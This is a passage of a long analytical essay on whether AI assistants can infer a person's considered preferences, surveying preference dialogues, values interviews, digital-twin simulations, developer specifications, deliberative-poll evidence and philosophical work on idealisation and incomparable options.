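If p1 is 0.95 and p0 is 0.05, U is 0.1. If both are 0.5, U is 1. After the last question, the language model and the conversation together serve as a reward model for that one person. A new behaviour counts as approved if p1 is greater than p0.

Twenty-one people took part in the orchard study, and nine others in a second study about a self-driving car that must either stay on course or swerve, harming different people or animals. The conversations took 16 to 18 minutes on average. Each participant then labelled 50 scenarios, and Blair and colleagues checked how well the system predicted labels it had not seen. They compared it with a version that collected comments on examples but left out the reflective dialogue.

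In the orchards, the reflective version reached a balanced accuracy of 68%, against 59% for the other version, a gain of 9 percentage points. Balanced accuracy gives equal weight to respectful and disrespectful cases, so guessing would score 50%. With the car, accuracy was 65% against 53%, a gain of 12 points. This gain is much less certain, since it comes from nine people and its 95% interval runs from 4 to 27 points.

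The orchard study also shows why a personal model can be worth having. Between them, participants used 12 features to judge respect, and only one pair relied on the same set. One person cared only about whether the agent stayed in its own orchard, while three others used seven features each. A small neural network trained on everybody's labels scored 48%, no better than guessing. People agreed more about the car, and an ordinary network trained on 30 labels from one person reached 79% on that task, well above the dialogue system. But the dialogue system used only six examples per person and ran on GPT-3.5, which is now very old.

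It is less clear whether reflection caused the gains. The dialogue may have helped people reach a better view, or it may have given the language model more text about the view they already had. Blair and colleagues report that their method did better even when participants' opinions stayed fixed. Only seven of the 21 people in the first study and one of the nine in the second revised their comments. Much of the improvement probably came from people communicating their existing views better. That improvement would still be useful to an assistant, but it is weaker evidence that the system found anyone's considered preference.

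The system also influenced the answers it later had to predict. Several participants changed their idea of respect after the language model suggested features they had not considered. Someone who had never thought about rubbish until the system mentioned it might then label the scenarios with rubbish in mind, and predicting those labels correctly would count as a success for the system. Participants labelled the scenarios immediately after the conversation, so the study can't show whether their new definitions would have lasted a week.

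### Questions that need not end

The second loop has a further problem with people who are undecided. Suppose Ana uses a system like this to teach her assistant which job offers would suit her. At first it has no information about her father, so it gives equal probabilities to the new offer suiting her or not, and U is 1. After an hour of questions, it has a great deal of information about him. If Ana is still torn, the probabilities may still be equal, in which case U is still 1.

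The formula gives the same result for an ignorant model and one that correctly predicts that the person can't decide. Another question is useful in the first case, but in the second Ana will only repeat that she doesn't know. The procedure always asks about the case with the highest U and doesn't remove a case after asking about it, so it could keep asking about the same offer without ever reaching the threshold. This could not happen in the experiments because Blair and colleagues limited each person to one round of each loop to save time.

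Adding an "undecided" label would not fix the formula. If the model gave that label a probability of 0.9 and the other two 0.05 each, the difference between p1 and p0 would still be zero. The final reward model would also fail to distinguish near-indecision from a clear preference, since it approves the offer at p1 = 0.51 and p0 = 0.49 just as it would at 0.99 and 0.01. The first loop has a similar weakness, because Ana could truthfully confirm that her view is stable if she consistently can't choose.

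The system needs to estimate how much Ana's next answer would change its predictions. That amount is large when the system has little data about her, and close to zero when it has plenty and she is torn. *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026) describes a simpler step in this direction, a system that imitates a particular person's judgements. It first predicts whether the person has any preference between two options, and predicts which one they prefer only if they have a preference. Adding that first prediction would let a dialogue stop when the model predicted with high confidence that Ana had no preference. But the single label "neutral" would not distinguish between finding the two cities equally good and being unable to rank them.

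### Asking for the values behind a choice

All these methods try to predict a verdict. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Tan and colleagues, 2025) argues that verdicts leave out too much. If someone ranks career above relationships, the ranking is the same whether the person is ambitious or is giving in to social pressure. Researchers can try to correct for this by counting only fully informed choices, or by leaving out choices made under addiction. But then they have to decide what counts as full information or addiction, and they can't work that out from the ranking.

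Edelman and colleagues are also dissatisfied with values written as plain text. If a developer tells a model to be helpful and a student asks it for the answers to a take-home exam, "helpful" could mean giving the answers so that the student passes, refusing so that the student learns, or explaining the ideas without solving the problems. Edelman and colleagues propose *thick models of value*, which include some account of what a value is and how values support or correct each other, but leave people free to decide which values to hold.

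*What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord and colleagues, 2024) describes an interview method for identifying people's values, which it defines as criteria that people use in making choices and that are not merely means to something else. A language model asks someone about a difficult case, such as how ChatGPT should answer a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. Some participants first wanted an answer like "Don't do it, as it says in the Bible." On reflection, they paid attention to whether the girl could talk to trusted mentors with more experience of life, and whether she could connect the choice to her own faith and conscience. The system records criteria like these on a *values card*.

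In a second stage, participants judge whether a person would become wiser by moving from one value to another in a given situation. Their judgements form a network called a moral graph, which combines many people's values, but an assistant for one person mainly needs the interview. Ana's cards might mention work that challenges her and being around for her father's ordinary days. An assistant would learn more from these cards than from Tuesday's thumbs-up, and could also use them for decisions she has not faced yet, such as whether to take a part-time job nearby.

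Naming two values doesn't settle a conflict between them. Edelman and colleagues suggest that people can sometimes find a third value that explains when each of the others should come first. For example, respect for the person you are talking to may explain when to be honest and when to be tactful. Ana might find such a value. If she doesn't, her cards will describe the conflict accurately but won't resolve it. A moral graph built from other people's judgements could provide an answer, but it would reflect their view of wisdom rather than hers.

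Restricting the cards to values that are not merely means to an end can also leave out practical facts that matter to a decision. Edelman and colleagues give "acquiring wealth" as an example of what an interview should exclude. But if Ana needs a higher salary to pay for her father's care, the money matters a great deal to her choice. An assistant would have to keep such facts alongside the cards.

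Participants overwhelmingly endorsed their cards, and many said that the interview gave them a clearer idea of what mattered to them. In a representative sample of Americans, 89% thought that the process and its result were fair. These results are encouraging, but people may readily endorse a well-phrased description of themselves that a language model has just helped to write. Edelman and colleagues warn that, after a long conversation, it is hard to distinguish what users would have said themselves from suggestions they accepted. Their warning is about plain-text methods, but it also applies to Blair's dialogue and probably to the values interview. Edelman and colleagues describe thick models as "still mostly theoretical" and leave open whether values collected this way can guide an assistant to act as users would endorse.

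### Simulating the person

An assistant could also learn a lot about Ana in advance and then question a simulation of her. Christiano's formal definition based the simulation on data about a person's brain. Researchers now use interviews and questionnaires instead, and often call the simulation a digital twin.

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, used an AI to interview 1,052 American adults for about two hours each about their life stories and their views on social issues. In the current version of the study, Claude Opus 5.5 reads a person's transcript and answers survey questions as that person would. The researchers compared its answers with the participants' own on 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running study of American attitudes. Participants also took the survey again two weeks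 later.

| Basis of the prediction | Agreement with the person's first answers |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| The most common answer in the sample | 59.3% |
| Demographic details | 60.4% |
| Other survey answers | 69.3% |
| Interview | 69.4% |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| Interview and other survey answers, with a smaller model fine-tuned on other participants | 75.2% |
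| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

People match their own earlier answers only 79.5% of the time, so researchers often divide a simulation's score by that figure. By this measure, the simulation that scored 72.8% is about 92% as accurate as the person. But always guessing the most common answer, without knowing anything about the person, would score about 75% on the same measure, so most of the 92% doesn't depend on knowing the individual.

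Digital twins built from Twin-2K-500, a 2025 dataset with more than 500 answers from each person, have a similar record. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) reports that its basic twins were 71.7% accurate, or about 87.7% as accurate as people were at repeating their own answers. They reproduced only about half of the behavioural effects that researchers tested. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026), which tried to predict personality scores, found that many models had low average errors while predicting scores close to those expected of people in general.

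Park and colleagues checked for this problem by comparing simulations of a person with both the real person and a generic simulation. A simulation given only demographic details matched the person 61% of the time and the generic simulation 75% of the time. One given the interview and survey answers matched the person 73% of the time and the generic simulation 64% of the time. Detailed information seems to make a simulation more like the individual.

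It did not help with behaviour in five economic games, in which people made choices about real money. The best-informed simulation had an average error of 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.28 for predicting the sample average for everyone and 0.21 for people's own repeated choices. The simulated people stayed too close to the choices that would earn the most money, and information about the real person did not reduce this. *AI-Moderated Interviews for Market Research and Digital Twins Calibration* (2026) found something similar in two marketing tasks, where twins were "significantly more System-2 than their own humans". System 2 means slow, deliberate thinking.

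When a twin deliberates more than the real person, the extra deliberation comes from the language model, and there is no reason to expect it to lead where the person's own reflection would. The twin is therefore not necessarily closer to the person's idealised self. For example, Ana's own reflection might lead her to give more weight to her father's company, while a simulation biased towards earnings might give more weight to the salary.

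The accuracy figures also measure agreement with ordinary survey answers. A perfect score would mean that the simulated Ana answered the survey as the real Ana does. Park and colleagues found that the interviews contained explicit answers to about one survey question in ten, and some basis for inferring the answer to about four in ten. If Ana has not yet formed a preference between the two cities, her transcript can't contain one, and the model has to supply the reflection itself.

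### Written instructions

Developers also write down how a model should treat the people it serves and train it to behave that way, which requires no record of any user's considered preferences. In *Claude's new constitution*, Anthropic calls its document on Claude's values and behaviour a crucial part of training. It hopes that explaining the reasons for its guidance will make the model more likely to learn good values.

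Askell and Carlsmith write in *Claude's Constitution* that they want helpfulness to reflect care for people's "deep interests and intentions", not "naive instruction-following or pleasing the user". This comes close to asking the model to serve considered preferences. They also want Claude to treat people as "intelligent adults who are capable of determining what is good for them". When Ana asks for her acceptance letter on Tuesday night, care for her deep interests might favour raising doubts, while respect for her ability to decide might favour doing as she says.

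The constitution mostly leaves such conflicts to the model's judgement. Askell and Carlsmith worry that a model trained on a narrow rule can learn a broader lesson from it. For example, a model that must always recommend professional help when someone discusses emotions, even when this doesn't serve the person, may learn to care more about protecting itself than about the person. But they concede that rules make behaviour more predictable and mistakes easier to identify, and that rules make most sense when mistakes would do serious harm. A rule may therefore make sense for a letter that commits Ana to leaving her home.

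OpenAI states in *Our approach to the Model Spec* that it intends to optimise answers for the user's benefit, not for revenue or for time that does the user no good. It also wants a model working as an agent to fill in the details of incomplete instructions itself, while carefully controlling its effects on the outside world. The October 2025 version of the Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) adds that the assistant should work out which of its actions depend on a guess about what the user wants, and ask clarifying questions "as appropriate".

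In Ana's case, this means the assistant can fill in the details of a draft itself, because a draft commits her to nothing. It should ask before sending the draft, because sending it makes sense only if she wants the job. This is better than a rule based only on the model's uncertainty, because it also depends on what the action would do. However, a clarifying question works best when the user has an answer to give. The phrase "as appropriate" also leaves the model to judge how often to ask.

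The main weakness of written instructions is that they give a model an aim but no evidence about the particular person. A model can try to serve Ana's deep interests and still be wrong about what they are. Edelman and colleagues criticise plain-text approaches, including the Model Spec, and "deep interests" can be read in as many ways as "helpful".

### Tests against what people later conclude

To test any of these routes properly, researchers would record a prediction about a particular person, give that person time and information, and then compare the prediction with the person's conclusion. The prediction should match that conclusion better than the person's first answer does. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) defines a similar standard, called reflective endorsement, which measures how far people still support a course of events when they judge it by the preferences they have at the end.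 The result depends on when researchers ask, since Ana might endorse the move after a month and regret it after a year. Researchers must also choose how to ask and which alternatives the person should consider.

None of the five routes has passed such a test on a personal decision that took days or weeks of thought. Evans and colleagues did predict particular people's later answers, but those answers came within minutes and concerned matters of fact. The hindsight-trained shopping chatbot earned better ratings after buyers learned the truth. This did test it against a better-informed view, but only within one session and about a fact the experimenters had hidden. Blair's participants and those who made values cards gave their verdicts straight away. The developers' documents don't measure whether users later agree with what the model did.

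Asking people again after a delay does not by itself make their judgements considered. *PRISM-X* (2026) took models personalised on preferences people gave in 2023 and had the same people rate them in 2025. This can show whether old preferences still help two years later, but the participants rated conversations they had just had, so their ratings were new momentary choices.

Deliberative polls provide better data on reflection. Organisers survey a sample of the public, give participants balanced information and time for discussion, and then survey them again. *DeliberationBench* (2026) reports that average opinions often change substantially. *Before You Poll with LLMs* (2026) proposes giving simulated people the same information and comparing their shifts in opinion with those of the real participants. A model may correctly predict what a typical Republican believes but not how that belief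 changes after hearing both sides.

*From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (Jang, Min and colleagues, 2026) makes a comparison of this kind. In 2017 a South Korean panel considered whether to resume building two nuclear reactors. The researchers created 498 simulated participants from the records of real people in the first survey, and repeated the experiment with six language models. Among real panel members who chose a side, support for resuming was 57.0% at the start, 59.3% after they had studied the issue and 59.2% after a three-day session. In the simulated groups, support started between 29% and 89%. After the groups read summaries of the arguments and held three rounds of discussion, it ended between 31% and 49%, so all six models produced a majority against resuming, the side that had lost in the real panel.

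This is strong evidence against simulating reflection from a few facts about someone, but weaker evidence against richer simulations. Each simulated participant had only an age, sex, province, occupation and political party, far less than a two-hour interview provides. The organisers also had not released individual answers from the later surveys, so Jang and colleagues could compare only groups and could not check whether any simulated person changed their mind as the real one did.

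Their experiments also give reason to distrust the simulated discussion. Groups ended up with similar opinions even when participants could not see what the others had written. When the researchers presented an opposing argument as the participant's own previous statement, 81–93% switched sides. Fewer switched when the same argument came from another participant than when it had no source. If an assistant simulated Ana talking the move over with her father, her conclusion might depend more on what the model had already written for her than on anything he said.

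Researchers could test this more directly by giving people Park and colleagues' interview before a deliberative poll, and then comparing each person's final answer with their simulation's. They would also have to keep the answers of people who thought hard and remained undecided. The percentages from the Korean poll count only people who chose a side.

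## Why reflection may lead to different answers

People who are still undecided after careful thought may be undecided for different reasons, and a prediction of what they would prefer doesn't reveal the reason. Suppose Ana's assistant has read all her mail, interviewed her for two hours and simulated her as well as current methods allow. It still gives a 50% probability that she would accept the job on reflection. Now imagine replaying the next month of her life a hundred times. In each replay she has all the facts and enough time, but small things vary, such as which friend she calls first. At least four patterns could lie behind the 50%:

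- Ana accepts in every replay, or declines in every replay. Her considered preference is definite, but the assistant can't tell what it is.
- She accepts in 50 replays and declines in the other 50, and is sure of her answer each time. This is *path dependence*: reflection ends in different places according to the order of information, arguments and experiences.
- Her wishes still conflict at the end. If she goes, she will want to have stayed, and if she stays, she will want to have gone.
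- She thinks the question through calmly and neither prefers one city nor finds them equally good, so there is no ranking for the assistant to predict.

From outside, all four can look like the same hesitation. But better data about Ana would only help much with the first. A little algebra shows why it wouldn't remove path dependence. Let f be the share of replays in which Ana accepts. The assistant doesn't know f, but its guesses about f average 0.5. If "accept" counts as 1 and "decline" as 0, the variance of the outcome, as the assistant sees it, is 0.25. This divides into two parts:

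0.25 = E[f(1 − f)] + Var(f),

where E is the average over the assistant's guesses. If Ana's preference is definite but unknown, f is either 0 or 1. The first part is then zero, and all the uncertainty is in Var(f), which better data can reduce. If the assistant knows that f is 0.5, Var(f) is already zero, and the whole 0.25 comes from differences between the routes she might take. The formula assumes that every replay ends in "accept" or "decline", so it leaves out an Ana who ends with conflicting wishes or no ranking.

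### Spread and muddle

In 2004, Yudkowsky used the term *spread* for an extrapolated wish that is unpredictable because several outcomes are likely. For example, someone might have a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow. Yudkowsky says the 30% could come from quantum randomness, from something already fixed that the AI doesn't know, or from a calculation too long for the AI to finish.

Spread therefore covers both an assistant's ignorance and a person's path dependence. Combining the two makes some sense for the AI that Yudkowsky had in mind, which might have a complete readout of someone's brain. If such an AI still couldn't predict a wish, the wish might well be open. An assistant that knows Ana mainly from her mail can't conclude this, because most of the spread in its predictions may come from its own ignorance.

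Self-contradictory wishes, which Yudkowsky calls *muddle*, are a separate problem. The man who would be unhappy with or without a banana was muddled, and Fred can be muddled about the diamond too. Suppose he refuses to consider that it might be in box B or to discuss what should happen if he is wrong, but would still be indignant to find box A empty. Neither box would satisfy him, even though his reaction is easy to predict and there may therefore be no spread.

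Yudkowsky says spread and muddle both add to the "chaos" in an extrapolation. When there is too much chaos, he wants a young AI to leave the problem pending and call a programmer, or suspend itself, or shut down in a controlled way, rather than guess. Where humanity's future depends on decisions that people have not yet made, he wants the AI to keep the options open and wait.

Neither spread nor muddle describes a person who finishes reflecting and has no ranking. Her answer has no spread, because she would say the same thing in every replay. It need not be muddled either, since she might live contentedly in either city. An AI that checked only for spread and muddle could conclude that her wishes were clear, and then have to invent a preference between the cities. The philosopher Ruth Chang calls one form of this condition parity, where two options are comparable but neither is better and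 they are not equally good.

### Full information is not enough

Path dependence would be less of a problem if one route of reflection were the right one, because the assistant could ignore the others. In 2021 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argued that it is very hard to say what would make a route right.

Carlsmith starts with a robot whose programmers have written "maximise paperclips" into a separate slot in its code. They could give it more knowledge and a better brain, and check that it still wanted paperclips. People have no such slot. Their desires, beliefs and habits are tangled together, and an idealisation procedure is supposed to turn these into definite values. Its designers can't require it to leave the person's values unchanged, because the values are what the procedure is meant to produce. They also can't check the result against an independent truth about value, because on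 the view Carlsmith is criticising there isn't one. Yet some procedures clearly don't count, such as rewiring a person's brain until it becomes that of someone who wants only to eat bricks.

Designers could try to specify the right procedure without consulting the person's attitudes. The natural candidate is to ask what the person would want if they knew every fact. But someone who knew every fact would be very strange. Joe Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, who wants a world full of light bouncing between tiny mirror-like machines. This "galaxy Joe" says the machines are computing something that Carlsmith has no concept of, which is a bit like happiness, though probably not conscious. Carlsmith would prefer a world of happy puppies, but galaxy Joe says choosing it would be a terrible mistake.

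By assumption, Joe would agree with galaxy Joe if he went through the same process of reflection. But he can't tell from this whether the process would show him something precious or turn him into someone alien to his present self. Yudkowsky would say that the result is a long distance from the present Joe. Carlsmith also worries that there may be no fact about which of them is right.

His next example doesn't require a bigger brain. Suppose a novel regularly turns its readers into egoists, and an altruist learns that it would do the same to her. The book contains no falsehoods or errors of logic. Should her idealised self have read it? She might call its effect brainwashing now, but after reading it she would say it had shown her the truth. A test that distrusts any persuasion that would work whatever its content, such as a speaker who could convince you of anything, wouldn't rule out this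 novel, because its content is what persuades readers. The test would also rule out ordinary attachments, since someone who loves their home town would probably have loved a different one if they had grown up there.

Carlsmith also draws on a point associated with David Hume, that you can learn from facts how to get what you want, but not what to want for its own sake. If Ana is torn between challenging work and her father's company after learning many facts, she may be equally torn after learning all of them. The order in which she learns them may matter too. In Carlsmith's example, you meet someone who loves the Stoics, move to another state with her, read Seneca and make libertarian friends. If you had met someone else, you might have ended up with different values. Even an idealised self who eventually reads every book could end up with different values depending on the order, because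 the early books may affect what the later ones mean to them.

Designers could narrow the possibilities by requiring the idealised self to be empathetic, imaginative or calm, but each requirement is a value judgement. No fact about the world establishes that Ana is a better judge of what she should care about when she is calm than when she is upset about her father, even though many people would trust her calm decision more.

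### Letting the person choose the procedure

If the designers instead used whatever procedure the person actually favours, they might still not get a single answer, because Ana may be as torn about procedures as she is about cities. She might trust a long talk with her father on some days and a list of pros and cons on others. Carlsmith imagines Bob, whose design for a moral parliament depends on the weather, his breakfast and the order in which he has read certain books. If someone asked Bob which design best expressed his real plan, his answer might also depend on circumstances like these.

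Even if Ana has a clear view about procedures, it is not obvious that this view should outrank her other attitudes. Carlsmith describes someone who wants a co-worker to suffer and wishes she didn't have that desire. Most people would side with the wish, but it is also a desire, and being about another desire doesn't obviously give it more authority. And if Ana's present view of the procedure is final, she can never be wrong about it, yet people do change their minds about such things. For example, someone may decide that their favourite method of reasoning is flawed because it implies that they should give up something they cherish.

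Defining the right procedure as the one Ana would choose if she were idealised is circular, because we would first need to know how to idealise her. Carlsmith compares it to saying that the best voting system is the one that the best voting system would elect. The clause of CEV about extrapolating people as they wish to be extrapolated points towards this definition.

Requiring that a person approve of a procedure after going through it is too weak a test. If someone brainwashed you into caring only about paperclips, you would probably approve of the brainwashing, because it taught you to pursue what you now think matters. The converted egoist would likewise recommend the novel that converted them.

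Adding more checks doesn't help, because there is no natural place to stop. Ten copies of Joe could think about a question for a thousand years, with another ten checking each step for just as long, and a hundred copies with a billion years might still catch mistakes they missed. In practice people stop when they run out of time, but this procedure is supposed to define what is good for Joe, so a limit chosen for convenience would become part of the definition.

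### What the replies can rescue

Carlsmith's argument shows only that different routes could lead to different answers. He accepts that most careful routes might end in roughly the same place once we exclude obvious mistakes. But when a reader asked for his guess, he said he expected the answers to depend a fair amount on where people start.

Some people might bet on convergence anyway, reasoning that if reflection doesn't converge, all its results are equally good and nothing is lost. Lukas Gloor, who has written a series on moral anti-realism, objected in a comment that this bet suits people whose values are still unformed, but that someone with firm convictions could lose what they care about to the accidental result of one procedure. Ana may be both kinds of person. She has no firm view about which city to live in, so she risks little by exploring that question. But if she is certain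 that she won't leave her father without help, a procedure that changed her mind about that could do real damage.

Possible selves can also agree about some things while disagreeing about others. Hardly any plausible version of Joe wants to eat as many bricks as he can, so devoting his life to it would be a mistake, whatever else his idealised selves disagree about. Nearly every plausible Ana would want to read the employer's message before Friday, would want proper care for her father, and would be angry if the assistant sent the letter while she slept. Many of an assistant's everyday decisions are like this, so partial agreement is the most useful reply for an assistant's purposes. It doesn't help with the choice between the cities, because the possible Anas disagree about that.

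Paul Christiano had claimed only that his formal definition in *A formalization of indirect normativity* (2012) met a "not terrible" standard. Commenting on Carlsmith's essay, he agreed that "what an idealised version of me would judge good" fails as a definition of goodness but thought it was still a useful guide. To limit the problem, he suggested idealising in small steps, with the person at each step approving the next. Today's Ana would approve of getting a good night's sleep. The rested Ana would approve of reading all her mail, and the informed Ana might then approve of a weekend in the other city. Brainwashing would be ruled out as a first step because today's Ana would refuse it.

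Christiano expects this method to lose much of its value once it has dealt with the most obvious and urgent problems. After that, people still face hard questions about which kind of idealisation is best. He adds that even simple steps involve value judgements, because a person is not a coherent whole and different processes may favour different desires. Small steps protect Ana from changes she would reject, but she might approve of visiting the city either before or after talking to her father, and the two orders could lead to different decisions.

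Carlsmith says he would be willing to defer to a version of himself produced this way. He also describes a ghost version of himself who can travel anywhere in space and time but isn't much cleverer than he is. He trusts this ghost a great deal, but if it went on to build a civilisation of copies and stranger minds, he would gradually become unsure whether to trust the results. He concludes that possible selves are advisers, and that the actual person has to decide which to listen to. That decision may partly create the person's values, in which case an assistant can't discover them beforehand.

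### Choosing whom to trust

In a 2022 paper in *Synthese*, the Cambridge philosopher Alex Horne turned a similar idea into a definite proposal. His main example is Greenie, who wants health, good relationships and interesting work, and also has a very strong desire to protect the environment. Idealising Greenie removes some options. For instance, if she dreamed of being a famous athlete, she might change her mind after learning how boring she would find the training. Idealising her also adds options she had never considered, just as someone who has never heard of kiwi fruit may have a reason to try one.

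Several fully informed and coherent versions of Greenie therefore remain, all of which started from the same actual Greenie. One is a conservationist, another is a marine biologist, and a third is a banker who invests in green technology. Another may be an eco-terrorist who despises the conservationist's comfortable life, while the conservationist is horrified by her violence.

Horne considers choosing the idealised self closest to the actual Greenie. But closeness could mean keeping the largest number of her desires, the strongest ones or those she has held longest, and these measures may select different selves. Horne also thinks each idealised self is equally Greenie with her errors removed, so resemblance to today's Greenie gives none of them extra authority.

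The idealised selves could also vote by ranking the options, with higher-ranked options getting more points. Horne is fairly confident that some voting rule could always produce an answer, but doubts that it would mean much to Greenie, who couldn't do the calculation herself. If someone told her the result, she might learn that the winning career got its votes for reasons that contradict each other, and feel no motivation to pursue it.

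Horne's own proposal is modelled on trusteeship. If Greenie could see all her idealised selves, along with their values and plans for her life, the one she would choose to trust gets the authority to decide what she should do. A trustee acts on their own best understanding of someone's interests and needn't follow that person's current wishes. Greenie would therefore be choosing a whole outlook on her life rather than the career that looks most attractive today.

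One objection is that this gives the final choice to the ill-informed, weak-willed person whom idealisation was meant to correct. Horne replies that idealisation has already corrected for these flaws by then. All the candidates are well informed and coherent, so whichever one Greenie chooses, she won't be relying on a false belief about what is in the glass or the box. The choice among them is up to her. If she later changes course, she can't simply return to her earlier list of selves, because her new idealised selves will take account of the commitment she made and the consequences of breaking it.

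People already think about big decisions in a similar way. Someone may turn down a powerful job because they don't want to become the person it would require. Ana may find it easier to choose between two possible futures than between two cities, because each future includes a job, a home and a relationship with her father.

But the proposal depends on Greenie having a definite answer when she sees all the candidates, and Horne accepts that the problem returns if she doesn't. Ana might trust the ambitious version of herself on Tuesday and the version who stayed on Wednesday. No real person could look at every candidate, so an assistant would have to prepare a shortlist, which could affect the choice. Horne makes a good case for leaving the decision with the actual person, but the proposal gives the assistant much less help in predicting what she will decide.

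### What deliberation does to people's opinions

Nobody can observe unlimited reflection, but deliberative polls show that a few days of it tend to change people's opinions. In nine national polls, attitudes shifted significantly on 72% of 58 measures, according to *The impact of deliberation on participants’ opinions* by Involve, a British charity that promotes public participation.

Figures like these can hide changes in individuals' views. Han, Fishkin and Luskin, in *Deliberation and Net Attitude Change*, distinguish between gross change, which counts every individual who moves, and net change in the group. If 30 people in a group of 100 become more favourable to a policy and 30 become less favourable by the same amount, the average stays the same although 60 people have moved. The average may be enough for a government that wants to know what the public thinks, but an assistant that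 serves one of the 60 has to account for that person's change.

In a Danish poll in 2000, a representative sample of 364 people discussed whether Denmark should adopt the euro. *How deliberation makes better citizens* (Hansen and Normann Andersen, 2007) reports considerable changes in opinion during the process. According to Involve, support rose from 45% to 56% and opposition from 37% to 43%, so the share who took neither side fell from 18% to 1%.

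By this measure, deliberation led almost everyone to take a side, but at least 20% of participants changed their minds more than once along the way. If the poll had ended earlier, the researchers might have recorded a different considered view for these people. This doesn't prove path dependence, because someone can change sides several times before reaching an answer they would have reached by any route. Taking a side also doesn't show that a person has ranked the options, since voters know they will have to say yes or no. A survey three months later found that participants had kept their knowledge of the arguments on both sides.

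Deliberation can settle people's views more on some questions than on others. In a citizens' panel on health policy priorities, more deliberation made participants more open to change on some questions and more entrenched on others. In an online Danish poll about a medical screening programme, 27% more people formed an opinion about its economics, but only 10% more formed one about its ethical dilemmas. That gap fits Hume's point, although a single poll is weak evidence for it.

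Reflection can also lead people to prefer a new option. Before Australia's referendum on becoming a republic, participants in a deliberative poll came to favour an indirectly elected president, which had not appealed to them at first. Something similar could happen to Ana once she learns she could work from home two days a week.

The evidence suggests that learning facts is not the only reason people change their minds, and that whom they talk to matters even when they all get the same briefing. Westwood (2015), in *The Role of Persuasion in Deliberative Opinion Change*, recorded who said what to whom in the small groups of a nationally representative event. Well-justified arguments that participants made directly to each other consistently predicted changes of opinion. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) also links opinion change to well-reasoned arguments, but finds that people take them up selectively.

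Even when people change their minds for good reasons, their conclusions may therefore depend on luck, because a good argument can only persuade those who hear it. *When Deliberation Produces Persuasion rather than Polarization* describes an experiment in which researchers randomly assigned people to small groups to discuss US fiscal policy, then estimated how each group's make-up had changed its members' views. Random assignment is about as close as anyone can get to observing how the same person's views would change after talking with different people.

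Group discussion might change people's views in ways that have little to do with the quality of the arguments. *Deliberative Distortions* lists three such effects: members may converge on the same attitude, become more extreme in the direction the group already leaned, or move towards the views of members who are male, better educated or richer. An idealised Ana should not favour the job just because the most confident person in her group did.

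People are also poor at judging whether their own views have changed. Finnish researchers held discussions with 135 people about nuclear power in 2006 and with 207 people about immigration in 2012. Afterwards, 78% of the first group and 72% of the second disagreed that their position had changed. The researchers compared these replies with questionnaires from before and after the discussions. The correlation between reporting a change and switching sides on particular questions was at most 0.19 for nuclear power and 0.24 for immigration. People who had moved further towards the extreme on their own side were somewhat less likely than others to report a change. Ana could therefore be sincere but mistaken if she said on Friday that she had felt the same way all week.

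An opinion that stays the same after reflection can still be a considered one. James Fishkin, who invented deliberative polling, argues that we should give less weight to views people have hardly thought about, but full weight to views that have survived good information and opposing arguments. If Ana's first instinct was to stay and she still wants to stay after a month of testing the idea, her preference deserves more weight than it did at first.

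All this evidence comes from public questions on which each participant had little personal influence. Ana's decision will change her own life, so she may think about it harder. She also has no panel of experts or trained moderator to make sure she hears both sides.

### Ana's hesitation

If Ana has a definite preference that the assistant doesn't know, one piece of evidence could change its prediction a lot. For example, it might find old letters in which she regretted turning down a similar job for family reasons and wrote that she would never do so again. If all later evidence supported the same prediction, the assistant's ignorance would be a good explanation for its original 50% estimate.

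If reflection is path dependent, Ana's answer may depend on the order of events in her week, which the assistant might not know even if it learned everything about her as she is now. Suppose she spends Wednesday with her future colleagues and Thursday at the doctor's with her father. By Thursday she may already think of the job as hers and of her father's care as something to arrange from the new city. If she goes to the doctor first, she may treat her father's care as fixed and see the job as a threat to it, even though she would have the same facts by Friday in either case.

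The assistant could look for this by simulating the week in both orders, but any difference might come from the simulation, because a simulated Ana might be as easily led as the simulated Korean panellists were. The assistant also affects the real order of events, because it sorts her mail. If it predicts that she will accept and puts the message about working from home at the top, she may accept partly because she read that message first. The prediction would then look accurate even if another order would have led her to decline.

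Ana's wishes might also conflict. She may want her father to ask her to stay, but know she would resent him if he did. She may want to be someone who never puts work before family, but also someone who doesn't give up a career out of guilt. More thought could resolve the conflict, for example if she realised she mainly wants her father to have a say in the decision. If it doesn't, the assistant could predict with some confidence that she will be unhappy with either choice, and still not know which one she would make.

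She may also reach Friday with no resentment, no unread messages and no arguments left to consider. She can imagine a good life in each city, and she could choose either without feeling she had betrayed herself. But she doesn't think the two lives are equally good, and she would be offended if someone suggested tossing a coin.

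## When reflection ends and neither option is better

A coin toss is a sensible way to choose between two equally good options, because it doesn't matter how the coin lands. Ana's objection to the coin suggests her options are not equally good, and philosophers have a way to check. Suppose on Thursday the employer adds 1,000 a year to the salary. Ana would rather have the job with the extra money than without it, but she still prefers neither the job nor staying. If the two had been exactly equal on Wednesday, any improvement to the job would have made it the better option.

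Chang (2017), in *Hard Choices*, calls this the *small-improvement argument*. Applied to Ana, it has five steps:

1. Taking the job is neither better nor worse than staying.
2. Taking the job with 1,000 more is better than taking the job.
3. Taking the job with 1,000 more is not better than staying.
4. If taking the job and staying were equally good, anything better than one would be better than the other. Steps 2 and 3 would then contradict each other, so the two are not equally good.
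5. Taking the job is therefore neither better than staying, nor worse, nor equally good.

All the comparisons must use the same standard, such as how good Ana's life would be overall. If 1,000 is too little for her to care about, the employer can make it 2,000. A raise of 100,000 might well end her indecision, but the argument works as long as one real improvement leaves her undecided.

The idea is older than Chang's name for it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, Leonard Savage hinted at it in 1954, and Joseph Raz used it in 1986 to compare successful careers as a lawyer and as a clarinettist. Some versions are about what a person prefers, and others are about which option is better. Ana could be wrong that neither city would be better for her, even though she can hardly be wrong about preferring neither.

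### What a perfect predictor would find

If a predictor had complete information about Ana, her father and both cities, its results would depend on why she can't rank the two options. Philosophers offer four main explanations.

| Explanation | How the two options compare | What the predictor would find |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden ignorance | One is better, or they are equal, but Ana can't tell | The answer that Ana has missed |
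| Vagueness | "Better" has no exact boundary, and the options fall in the blurred area | Several acceptable ways to make "better" precise, which give different answers |
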